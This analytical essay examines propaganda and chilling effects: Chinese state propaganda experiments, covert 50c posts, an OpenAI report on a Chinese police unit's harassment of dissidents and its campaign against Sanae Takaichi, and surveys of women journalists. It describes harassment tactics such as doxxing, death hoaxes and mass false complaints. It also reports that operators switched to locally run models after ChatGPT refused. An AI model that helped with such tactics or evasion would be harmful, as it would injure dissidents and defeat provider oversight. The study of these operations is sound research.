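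Soft propaganda had no detectable effect on willingness to protest. Hard propaganda reduced it by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale when participants read an order to keep the lockdowns and then an order to end them. As a share of the scale, that is a little over half the effect in Huang's experiment. Yang and Zhu suggest that a state looks powerful when it can contradict itself openly. But when participants read only the order to reopen, the effect was 0.088 points and could easily have been chance. These participants were more likely to think that the authorities would regard the protest as rightful, presumably because people protesting a local lockdown would now be on the central government's side. A show of state strength therefore deters people less when they think they are doing what the state wants.

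All of these experiments measure what people say they would do about protests that most of them will never face. Real protests are a harder test of whether propaganda deters people. After years of heavy propaganda for Zero-COVID, protests broke out across China in November 2022, and the authorities dropped nearly all restrictions early the next month. Nobody knows how many more people would have protested without the propaganda, but it did not deter everyone.

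Chinese officials also seem to want more than obedience from their audience. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) argues that softer propaganda can win people over by appealing to emotion, challenging the view that propaganda mainly intimidates. Newer evidence in Zhang and Liu's *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* is less favourable. The study analysed seven million posts by 96 state-owned media accounts from 2009 to 2023 and found a sharp rise in propaganda packaged as entertainment. In two experiments, such propaganda did not strengthen people's emotional attachment to the government. Huang acknowledges that lower-level officials may also produce crude propaganda because it is easier to make and they are used to it, rather than as a signal.

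### Hidden posts that change the subject

The Chinese government also publishes propaganda under false identities, using hidden commenters nicknamed the "50c party" after a rumoured fee per post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that these commenters hardly argue at all, though most journalists and scholars had thought that they argued with critics online.

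The evidence came from Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the district's Internet Propaganda Office. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them. From these emails, the researchers extracted 43,757 posts that they knew the government had fabricated. Earlier studies had no such confirmed posts. More than 200 government agencies had contributed nearly all of the posts, and the researchers found no sign of bots or of payment per post.

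When the researchers sorted a random sample of 200 posts by hand, none argued a controversial point or taunted a foreign country. They estimated that 80% of the whole archive was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and that another 14% was uncontroversial praise or suggestions. Because commenters might have reported only their most cheerful posts, the researchers also collected 167,977 posts directly from the accounts named in the emails. Cheerleading was still the largest category, at 51%, and argument made up 6%.

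To find fabricated posts in counties without leaked emails, King and colleagues looked for accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had ten or fewer followers. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of these accounts' posts were cheerleading. The researchers checked this method by posing as ordinary users and asking account owners whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the known commenters from Zhanggong and 19% of users whom the researchers had no reason to suspect.

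The estimate of 448 million posts a year, which Wu cites, is much less certain than the findings on content. The archive held 30,215 posts from a single year. The researchers multiplied this by about five, because they had found five times as many suspect accounts in the district as the emails named, and then scaled it up by the number of internet users, first to the province and then to China. But their figures imply about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi when scaling to the province and 14.68 million when scaling to China. Using either number both times gives about 328 million posts. That is still a huge number, but it assumes the district is typical of the country.

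About half of the estimated posts appeared on government websites. The rest made up less than 0.3% of the roughly 80 billion posts a year on commercial sites, too few to drown out much if spread evenly. But the commenters posted in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated an email about the unrest at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. the office was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to protests, while leaving ordinary criticism of the government alone.

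The Shanshan burst supports this reading well. The largest burst is more ambiguous. It consisted of over 18,000 posts about martyrs and veterans around Qingming, a festival for honouring the dead. The festival has been a focus for protest in China, but a propaganda office would probably post about martyrs then anyway. The researchers also could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

These posts cannot send Huang's signal, because propaganda shows the state's strength only if people recognise it as the state's. For the same reason, King and colleagues reject the idea that the posts warn people of surveillance. Chinese users were poor at spotting the real posts. In a sample of posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, 65% were argumentative or taunted foreign countries, which the real posts almost never did. The fabricated posts are good evidence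 that a state may run a vast covert operation without trying to win arguments, but not evidence of a chilling effect.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, distinguishes these methods with a classification that dates from Roberts's 2014 dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*. In testimony to the USCC, a US government commission on China, Roberts defined fear as censorship that threatens punishment, friction as censorship that makes information harder to find or spread, and flooding as censorship that distracts people or dilutes information.

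Fear works only on people who know about the threat. Roberts explained in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding redirect internet users without making the censorship obvious. A reader who gives up on a slow website may blame the connection. Roberts told the Asia Experts Forum that too much repression can backfire and deprive a government of information about its own population. The Chinese government therefore uses fear on journalists and opinion leaders, and friction and flooding on most other people, who are too busy to go to much trouble for political news.

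Of fear, friction and flooding, only fear produces a chilling effect, because the other two act on readers and leave speakers free to continue. The "cyber special operations" against Chinese dissidents that became public in 2026 rely mostly on fear, since they single out known critics. Zhanggong's posts about martyrs are an example of flooding.

Huang's participants lived under a government that could arrest them, so the results may not apply to elected leaders or to a foreign operator who has only fake accounts. Lutscher and Donnay, in *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies*, raise the possibility that authoritarian-style messages backfire in a democracy because people there expect leaders to behave differently. Arrests in Saudi Arabia suggest that even a state that punishes its critics may fail to silence others.

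### Whether cheap text weakens the signal

If propaganda deters people because it is expensive, language models might make it less effective by making it cheaper. If a weak government in the earlier example could also afford the campaign and ran it with probability 0.9, as a strong one does, seeing the campaign would leave the citizen's estimate that the government is strong at 0.5. Similarly, a target of harassment who knows that one person with a language model can send a thousand abusive messages has less reason to infer a powerful enemy.

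But imposing these messages on society always took more resources than writing them. Almost anyone could have written the poem about Xi, and on Huang's account, people were impressed by the state's capacity to impose such messages. A language model does not give a government control of the evening news or stop people from answering back. Easily generated text should therefore weaken displays that rely on the number of posts on an open platform, and have much less effect on displays that rely on control of the media.

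Even on open platforms, the signal weakens only if people know how little effort the posts took. A target who thinks a crowd wrote the generated messages will be as frightened as before. None of the experiments described here varied how much effort a message seemed to take. Researchers could do so by showing all participants the same barrage of posts and telling half the participants that one person produced it with AI.

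## China's "cyber special operations" against dissidents

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one organisation that appears to have tried both persuasion and silencing. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit a Japanese politician. The same user had the chatbot edit reports on attacks against Chinese dissidents, many of them living abroad. The user called this work "cyber special operations". The attacks on exiles are a form of transnational repression, a government's pressure on its critics abroad.

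### How the evidence came to light

The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish periodic status reports. OpenAI's investigators read the reports and then searched the internet for posts, accounts and websites that matched them. Lyngaas writes in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the official used ChatGPT like a diary.

Like the leaked Zhanggong emails, the status reports were internal documents, so nobody wrote them to impress the public. But people who report to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI also mostly had descriptions of what the teams had done, while the Zhanggong archive contained the fabricated posts themselves. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that all the status reports came from one account. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's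 summary of the reports, and OpenAI competes with the Chinese companies whose models the reports mention.

When a status report matches the public record, the team may have done what it claimed, or the writer may have taken credit for something already in the news. The most convincing matches therefore involve details that hardly anyone had noticed, such as a rare hashtag, while a match with an event that journalists had already covered is weaker evidence.

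The general picture has some outside support. In 2023, American prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass critics abroad, hacking into their livestreams and publishing a dissident's private details.

China denies the allegations. The day after the report came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that she did not "see any basis for this accusation" (Savov, *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*). A day later she called the allegations completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). Neither exchange appears in the ministry's English transcripts, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* and the one for February 27. Mao did not dispute any particular detail, so her denials do not help separate the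 true claims from the exaggerated ones.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user suggested six lines of attack:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
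- criticising Takaichi's position on immigration, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents
- stirring up complaints about the cost of living
- accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from Japan's relations with China
- spreading cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered the first five topics but not Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the team had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

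OpenAI found that hashtag in small quantities on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October. Accounts posted it with memes on the topics in the plan. One meme showed Takaichi pasted into a photograph with the representative of a nationalist group, and another was a complaint about the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. In November, accounts with the same memes began using a version of the hashtag that reads more naturally in Japanese. A YouTube channel posted one video under both versions, so the operators had probably corrected their own wording. Because the hashtag was so rare, these posts are strong evidence that the campaign in the status report was real.

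Almost nobody saw the campaign against Takaichi. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. The posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reaction, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. At the earlier illustration's rate of one changed vote per thousand readers, 108 views would change about a tenth of a vote. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* notes that Takaichi has since won a landslide election.

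OpenAI probably missed part of the campaign. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and nobody knows how many people saw their posts before then. The removals may also help explain why the campaign failed. It is therefore weak evidence about whether its messages could have persuaded Japanese voters, since so few had the chance to read them.

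The campaign began after Takaichi criticised China, so the operators may also have wanted to punish her and make other politicians more careful. But the campaign could not deter politicians who didn't notice it, and because the posts hid their origin, they couldn't advertise the Chinese state's strength either. In November, Takaichi went on to suggest that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan, which angered Beijing far more than her earlier criticism.

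### The attacks on dissidents

The user's reports mention more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. Some work by frightening the target, but many are aimed at the platform or the target's readers.

The most direct attempt at a chilling effect used the authority of another government. According to the user, Chinese operators posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Someone without citizenship could fear deportation after such a warning, which would make it a far more serious threat than an insult from a stranger, even though the operators had no power to carry it out.

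The user also described a website that published private information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. The name in the status report matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in May 2024 and linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network. In 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In another case, the team claimed to have used over 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about a pro-Taiwan account on X, and to have sent its owner terrorist images in private messages.

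Jie Lijian, a Chinese activist in California, was the subject of a death hoax. The user's report said that operators had made a false obituary and gravestone photographs and posted them in large numbers. The Chinese service of Voice of America, a US-funded broadcaster, reported in October 2023 that such material had spread that August. OpenAI also found an X account presented as Jie's "Funeral Committee", which tweeted an obituary on 24 August 2023. The hoax could have frightened Jie, because a false death notice resembles a death threat. It could also have led supporters to stop looking for Jie's posts, which would have reduced Jie's readership even if Jie was not afraid.

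The team also targeted the X account of Hui Bo, another dissident. The user said that operators posted abusive replies to Hui's tweets, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his responses. This is the opposite of a chilling effect, because the scheme depended on Hui saying more and on the platform acting against him. The team also claimed to have made dozens of copies of the account so that people searching for Hui would find the wrong one.

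OpenAI found that X had indeed restricted Hui's account by 29 November 2025, and that searches for Hui's name showed fake accounts above the real one. On Bluesky, a rival to X, it found five accounts impersonating Hui, all created on 5 December 2024. Smaller batches of accounts impersonated other critics, including Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's training school whom OpenAI had already listed among Spamouflage's targets. The user said the Bluesky accounts were meant to be in place before the dissidents could start using the site, which would bury the dissidents' posts from the start.

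The user also passed on a Chinese security official's account of another tactic, in which operators showed a social media company fake papers from an American county court in the hope that it would take something down. The official said the attempt was not completed but had potential.

In OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, writes that this is "not persuasion in the traditional sense" and calls it "the weaponization of platform governance". The second description fits the complaints about Hui and the forged court papers well, but it fits the fake immigration officials poorly, because that tactic involved no platform and its effect depended entirely on what the dissident feared.

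One X account connects these attacks with the campaign against Takaichi. In January 2025 it posted nine replies to a tweet by Li Ying, the dissident behind the popular account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher". Li had quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, and the replies insulted both and accused them of being foreign spies. The account then posted nothing until 19 November, when it posted six tweets attacking Takaichi, five with the operation's hashtag. An ordinary nationalist would be unlikely to stop posting for ten months and return with the same rare hashtag, even if they held all these opinions.

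### Grading the claims

The table labels each claim by the evidence OpenAI had for it. "Observed" means that OpenAI saw the activity directly, in ChatGPT's records or online. "Consistent with public traces" means that it found matching activity but could not prove who was responsible. "Operator only" means that the claim rests on the user's word and nobody outside the operation can check it.

| Claim | Grade |
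|---|---|
| The user asked for a plan against Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused | Observed |
| The team ran the hashtag campaign against Takaichi | Consistent with public traces (strong match) |
| The team spread false death notices for Jie | Consistent with public traces, though the press had already covered them |
| The team built the site that exposed dissidents' private information | Consistent with public traces, though OpenAI had already exposed the site |
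| The team created fake copies of Hui's accounts | Consistent with public traces |
| X restricted Hui's account | Observed |
| Thousands of false complaints caused the restriction | Operator only |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials | Operator only |
| Operators forged US court documents | Operator only |
| One province had 300 operators, and the work covered over 300 foreign platforms | Operator only |
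| Teams used locally run AI models | Operator only |
| Dissidents posted less or gave up | Operator only |

The claims about scale are plausible but impossible to confirm. The user said that 300 people in their province worked on influence operations and mentioned similar teams in other provinces. They described millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands abroad. The figure of 300 foreign platforms is high. Meta had linked Spamouflage to more than 50 apps in 2023, according to Freedom House's *中國媒體快報* (2023), the Chinese edition of its *China Media Bulletin*. OpenAI's summary uses the more cautious phrase "scores of platforms". The higher number may include many small forums and blogs where posting is easy but nobody sees the posts.

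Baker argues that the case should be judged by institutional capacity rather than by likes and retweets. Capacity matters because a permanent police unit can keep attacking the same person for years. But a staff of 300 shows only how much effort the government is making. A government can spend a lot on something that doesn't work, and the Takaichi campaign seems to be an example.

### Comparing the results

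One status report contains a tally. It says that the user's unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments. The share that passed this mark was therefore below

150 ÷ 50,000 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

The unit averaged about 250 posts and less than one popular post per platform. Even the 0.3% figure may be too high, because the operation claimed to have thousands of accounts that could share and comment on its own posts.

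However, the tally is not a clean measure of failed persuasion, because it covers the unit's foreign posts in general, and some of these could achieve their purpose without being shared. For example, the user described a smear that tied three dissidents to a sex scandal, and OpenAI found matching posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube and other sites when it searched for the three names together. Such posts can damage someone's reputation by turning up in a search, even if nobody comments on them.

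Hui's restricted account had 11,055 followers. The campaign against Prime Minister Takaichi would have needed about 100 memes as popular as its best one on Pixiv to get that many views. If the complaints caused the restriction, the attack could have cut Hui off from more readers than the Takaichi campaign reached with all the material OpenAI found.

It is far from clear that the complaints caused the restriction. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent them, and X might have restricted the account because of something Hui really wrote while arguing. Visitors could still reach the account by clicking through a warning screen, and OpenAI did not measure how many readers Hui lost.

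Measured per action, the attack on Hui may have been even less successful than the posts. The user claimed "thousands" of complaints without giving an exact number. If 5,000 complaints produced one restriction, the success rate would be 0.02%, a fifteenth of the rate at which the posts became popular. But the failed complaints matter little to an attacker if one restriction hinders everything the target publishes afterwards. By contrast, a propagandist whose post becomes popular has to start again with the next one.

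The comparison still does not show that silencing usually works. Hui is one case, and nobody knows how many others the teams attacked without result. OpenAI found that three accounts the user had named as targets, those of Hui, Li and the pro-Taiwan user, were still active on 30 November 2025.

### Whether the targets fell silent

The evidence for chilling effects in particular is even thinner. According to the user's reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether because of the harassment. OpenAI reasonably thinks that these claims "should not be taken lightly", given the physical and psychological pressure that the user described, but the claims come from people whose job was to produce this result. Testing them would require the targets' names and a record of their posts before and after the attacks.

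The three active accounts are weak evidence against a chilling effect. An account counts as active even if its owner now posts half as often or avoids certain subjects. Well-known dissidents may also be unusually determined, and investigators would find little trace of someone with 200 followers who quit after a week of threats.

Dissidents' public statements confirm the harassment more clearly than its effects. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written from the dissidents' side, welcomes the case as confirmation of what Li and others "have experienced for years". It also presents the 300 operators and 300 platforms as established facts, which goes further than OpenAI did.

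Jie had described more physical threats before the death hoax. In the run-up to the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, according to Chinascope's *Rights Activist in California Received Threats to His Life*, Jie suspected a man of stalking protesters at a demonstration in Hollywood. About a week later, a car hit Jie's bicycle and left him bruised. Jie's supporters suspected the Chinese government, but there is no proof that it was involved. Jie's activism seems to have continued after the crash and the hoax, since CBN News, an American Christian broadcaster, described Jie as a pro-democracy activist in Los Angeles around 2024.

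The same programme quoted Bob Fu, a former student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests who now runs a Christian charity in Texas. Fu said that Chinese agents had booked hotel rooms in his name in several American cities and then told the police that he was about to set off bombs. Fu also continued to speak out. But people who give interviews about their harassment have, almost by definition, not been silenced by it, so their accounts can't show how many others stopped speaking out.

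The user described much harsher methods inside China. Police arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Officers could make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters in the suspect's home town. Plain-clothes officers once put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if local people had made the posters. If these accounts are true, a critic abroad who receives an anonymous threat has good reason to worry about family at home.

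### What AI did and what people did

*Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, overstates the evidence by calling the attacks "AI-enabled". As far as OpenAI could tell, ChatGPT edited reports about the attacks and refused to plan the one against Takaichi. The posts investigators found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

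The operation may have used other models for more of its work. The user's reports mentioned using AI to monitor and profile people, translate, produce content and write internal documents. According to one monthly report, the province's teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A company such as OpenAI then cannot refuse requests or notice patterns in them.

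OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams used, and there is little public evidence of AI use. On Pixiv, one account labelled four of its five cartoons of Takaichi as AI-generated. The user also suggested that some false complaints included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. This would make mass reporting slightly more effective, because the teams could give fake proof to moderators who ask for it.

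The dates also make it less likely that the language models the user named played a large role. The death notices for Jie and the smear of the three dissidents go back to 2023, and the site with private information was online by May 2024. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The teams could have used earlier models, but people had been doing this kind of work by hand for years.

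People also did everything that involved physical force or official authority. They made the arrests, put up the posters and posed as immigration officials. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Lyngaas that the report "clearly demonstrates" how China uses AI to enhance its information operations. That is a reasonable reading of the user's claims, but nobody knows how much AI helped. A provincial staff of 300 suggests that AI had not yet replaced much of the labour. CyberScoop similarly describes AI as amplifying existing operations in most of the cases in OpenAI's report. Newer open-weight models could do more of the writing and research, leaving staff more time for each target.

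ChatGPT's refusal did little to slow the Takaichi campaign, which was under way within about two weeks. Axios reports that the team probably turned to Chinese models running on its own computers. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user came back to have ChatGPT edit status reports. If the user had used a local model for that too, OpenAI would have had no reports to compare with the four-view videos or the warning on Hui's account.

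## Surveys of women journalists under online attack

The claim that harassment drove some Chinese dissidents offline came from people whose job was to harass them, but the evidence on women journalists comes from surveys of the targets themselves. In a 2020 survey that UNESCO published, 30% of women journalists said they self-censored on social media because of online violence. In a similar survey for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, 45% said so in late 2025. The increase is large, but neither survey can show how much of the increase harassment caused, and the later one provides even less evidence about AI.

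### Who answered

*The Chilling* is based on a 2020 survey of journalists and media workers, 714 of them women. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares that survey's results with those of a 2025 survey, which also covered activists, human rights defenders and writers. Julie Posetti, a journalism professor in London, led the first study and is the lead author of the second.

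For the later survey, the researchers sent a questionnaire in five languages through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and groups that work on press safety and gender equality. They also used snowball sampling, in which respondents help recruit others. Of 1,588 people who gave valid responses, 874 answered all the key questions. The analysis covers the 641 women among them, who came from 119 countries, an average of about five per country. The 874 also included 210 men, but *Tipping point* does not report their answers.

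The researchers recruited people for the 2020 survey in much the same way. In 2025, they also invited the 2020 participants who had agreed to further research, so an unknown number of women answered both surveys.

These surveys did not use random samples. Someone who has suffered months of abuse has more reason to start and finish a long questionnaire about online violence than someone who has suffered none, so the results probably overstate how common such abuse is among women journalists in general. Posetti and colleagues say their findings are "not generalizable", but the press release, UN Women's *Tipping point* (2026), opens with the claim that nearly half of women journalists self-censor on social media.

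### Which figure describes whom

Two of the most quoted figures from the 2025 survey, 24% for AI-assisted abuse and 6% for deepfakes, are for all the women surveyed, not just the journalists. The journalists reported both at lower rates. Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) published the AI-assisted abuse figures in an earlier brief, also titled *Tipping point*.

| | All women | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other communicators |
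|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censor on social media | 41% | 45.3% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| Self-censor at work | 19% | 21.7% | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| Experienced AI-assisted abuse | 23.8% | 19.4% | 28.2% | 30.3% |
| Experienced deepfakes or manipulated images | 6% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 9.7% |

The professional groups overlap, because a woman could say that she was both a journalist and an activist.

To measure self-censorship, the researchers gave women a list of reactions to online violence and asked them to tick those they had had. The list included "I self-censor on social media" and "I self-censor at work". A woman could tick the first because she no longer argues with strangers about football or because she no longer posts about police corruption. The second option better indicates what the public loses, since it concerns the journalism itself. About half as many women ticked it as ticked the first.

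The 45% is also not the rate among targets. Of the 354 women journalists who said whether they had experienced online violence in their work, 74.9% said yes. Almost as many, 351, answered the question about self-censorship, so its base must include women who had not been attacked. If only targets ticked the box, the rate among them would be

0.453 ÷ 0.749 ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

### How much AI could explain

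The question about AI began "To the best of your knowledge". It needed that qualifier because a woman can usually recognise a fake video of herself, but she can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a threat. The deepfake figure may include material made without AI, because the category included "manipulated images/video", which people were making with ordinary editing software long before generative AI.

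Neither brief reports whether women who had experienced AI-assisted abuse self-censored more than those who had experienced other abuse, but the published percentages put some limits on AI's role. About 159 of the 351 journalists self-censored on social media, about 54 more than would have done so at the 2020 rate. Only about 16 reported deepfakes or manipulated images, so direct experience of these can account for at most 30% of the rise. About 61 reported AI-assisted abuse of any kind. They could account for the whole rise only if nearly all of them now self-censor and would not have done so without AI.

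Journalists were less likely than human rights defenders to report AI-assisted abuse but slightly more likely to self-censor on social media, which suggests that AI is not the main cause of self-censorship. This evidence is weak because the groups differ in many other ways, and a sexualised deepfake of one woman may also frighten colleagues who haven't been targeted.

### Why the figure rose

The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence was 73% in 2020 and 75% in 2025, a difference that could be due to chance. If the surveys are right, self-censorship rose because women reacted differently to attacks, not because many more women were attacked.

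One possible reason is that the attacks became more dangerous. The share of women journalists who linked online violence to stalking, assault or other abuse offline rose from 20% to 42%. In the deterrence inequality, that would mean a higher h (the harm an attack does) with little change in p (the chance of an attack). An environmental journalist in India told the researchers that online groups had called her a traitor, and that local political operatives who saw the posts then confronted her relatives. She and her colleagues began withdrawing from investigative reporting.

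But the increase could also come from who took part. Women who volunteered in 2020 for further research may have had the worst experiences, and the mix of countries may have changed. Posetti and colleagues' statistical test found that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but the test assumes two independent random samples, so it cannot rule out a change in the kind of women who answered. Still, the researchers recruited in similar ways both times, so much of the bias in the two figures should cancel out in the difference between them, and the remaining bias would have to be large to explain 15 points. Self-censorship probably did increase in these networks, though perhaps by less than the "50 per cent" in the press release, which is the same 15 points as a share of 30%.

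The share of women journalists who had reported online violence to the police also rose, from 11% to 22%, and the share who had taken legal action rose from 8% to 14%. But police responses could push women toward the silence their attackers wanted. Among women of all professions who went to the police, 24% said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects in public.

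### The missing comparison and the missing women

In *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis*, an article about the 2025 survey, Posetti and Williams (2026) write that "the chilling effect is verified". The survey can't support that claim because its question is worded on the assumption that online violence caused the self-censorship. A reporter who avoids a subject may fear trolls, but also a lawsuit, an editor or the government. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare journalists who had been attacked with similar journalists who had not.

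Even comparing targets with journalists who have not been attacked could understate the chilling effect, because fear spreads to the second group too, and they may already be holding back. Francesca Donner, the founder of the news site The Persistent, told UN Women that journalists wonder before they write a story whether it will bring an attack. *Gendered Inequalities in Online Harms* (2024) points out that merely being aware of online harms may affect people psychologically.

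The surveys may also miss women whom harassment drove out of journalism, since they are less likely to be on a professional mailing list. Suppose attackers target 100 journalists and ten quit. If 40 of the other 90 self-censor, a survey of working journalists finds a self-censorship rate of 44%, although half of the original 100 have quit or self-censor. Some women who quit did answer, including one who said she had resigned in December 2023 because of relentless pressure and was living on rice porridge. Nobody knows whether the bias from missing women who quit outweighs the opposite bias from recruiting volunteers who care about the subject.

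*Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence Against Politically Active Women* (Koch, Russo Riva and Steinert, 2025) reviewed 48 studies of journalists, politicians and activists, more than half of them based only on interviews or focus groups. Ten documented women giving up their roles. In a survey of 200 South Korean women journalists, those who had faced more harassment were somewhat more likely to want to leave the profession. Koch and colleagues call this link causal, but such a survey can't establish that, because journalists who already dislike the job may remember more of the abuse.

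The review also shows how much the results depend on the question asked. In one study, 4% of journalists had dropped a story after online harassment, while in another, 37% avoided certain stories. But in a survey of 226 activists, 54% said that online hate had made them more determined about their political views, and 33% felt motivated to keep taking part in debates.

### Surveys with random samples

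*Online Harassment, Digital Abuse, and Cyberstalking in America* (Lenhart, Ybarra and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem of volunteers by using a nationally representative sample. The report, published by the American research institute Data & Society, is based on a telephone survey of 3,000 people aged 15 and over. In the survey, 41% of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored what they posted to avoid harassment, compared with 33% of men of that age and 24% of internet users aged 30 and over.

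Young American women were holding back online years before generative AI, at about the same rate as the women in the UN Women survey. The questions and ages differ, so the match means little by itself, but it suggests that some of the 45% reflects caution that many women show online whatever their profession. Lenhart and colleagues also found that, among people who considered their experience harassment, women were almost three times as likely as men to have been scared by it.

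Fear may matter more than the number of attacks. *Silencing Women?*, an analysis of two large population surveys in Norway, found that more men than women had been harassed online, mainly because men received more hostile comments about their opinions. But targeted women were more likely than targeted men to become cautious about expressing their views in public. Rates from surveys of women should therefore not be applied to journalists of both sexes.

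The closest thing to a random-sample version of the UN Women survey comes from Finland. In *Self-censorship among online harassment targets* (2023), Celuch, Oksa and colleagues surveyed representative samples of 2,492 academics, 510 local politicians and 695 media professionals. They found that 64% of the politicians, 58% of the media professionals and 30% of the academics had experienced harassment connected with their work. One in five harassed professionals reported self-censoring, according to Tampere University's *Coping with online harassment depends on social media skills and strong support* (2024), a summary of Magdalena Celuch's doctoral research.

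That is a third of the 60% that the UN Women data could imply for journalists under attack. Volunteer bias probably explains part of the gap, but the Finnish samples also include men, and about half of the harassed people in them were academics. Finland is also safer for journalists than many of the 119 countries in the other survey, so a Finnish reporter has less reason to expect an online threat to turn into violence.

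Celuch and colleagues also found that women self-censored more, as did people with a high public profile and people who had suffered more frequent or more severe harassment. A chilling effect would explain the link with severity better than a general habit of caution would. Academics who felt supported by their colleagues self-censored less, as did politicians and media professionals who felt supported by their closest supervisor. Support may give people the courage to continue, but confident people may also find it easier to get support. *Unraveling the Digital Threat* (2024) similarly found that South Korean journalists who experienced more harassment reported more self-censorship and less engagement with the public.

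*Hate and harassment in academia* offers some experimental evidence on bystanders. Finnish university staff imagined a death threat against someone in their field, and they reacted more strongly when the victim was a close colleague than a stranger. An attacker who wants to frighten a whole newsroom may therefore need to threaten only one of its members. But the threat was imaginary, and people who react strongly to a threat may not fall silent.

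### Asking without asking

Another weakness of direct questions is that people may not answer truthfully. When the International Press Institute interviewed journalists for *Finland sees chilling effect from online harassment against journalists*, none said they had resorted to self-censorship, but most said they measured their words carefully on "hot" topics to avoid an avalanche of threats and insults. By most definitions that is self-censorship, but reporters may be reluctant to use a word that suggests they have failed at their job. Other respondents may exaggerate, especially if they hope a survey will persuade platforms to act.

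A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing it. Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 journalists into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend" and "I have appeared on television". Each journalist says how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth, "I dropped a story because I feared online abuse". If the first group's average is 1.80 and the second's is 2.12, the fifth statement must account for the difference:

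2.12 − 1.80 = 0.32.

An estimated 32% of the journalists have dropped a story. If only 20% admit it when asked directly, about 12% are hiding it. A journalist who answers that all five statements apply to her reveals that she has dropped a story, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

A list experiment needs far more respondents than a direct question to be equally precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on the 32% is 12 points either way, compared with 2.5 points for the direct question. The true figure could be as low as 20%, which would mean that nobody was hiding anything. With only the 351 journalists from the UN Women survey, the margin would be about 21 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. They recommend first working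 out whom respondents might be hiding their answers from, how likely respondents think that person is to find out, and what they expect would happen next. A journalist who fears only an editor's disapproval may answer an outside researcher honestly, in which case a list experiment would lose precision without reducing bias.

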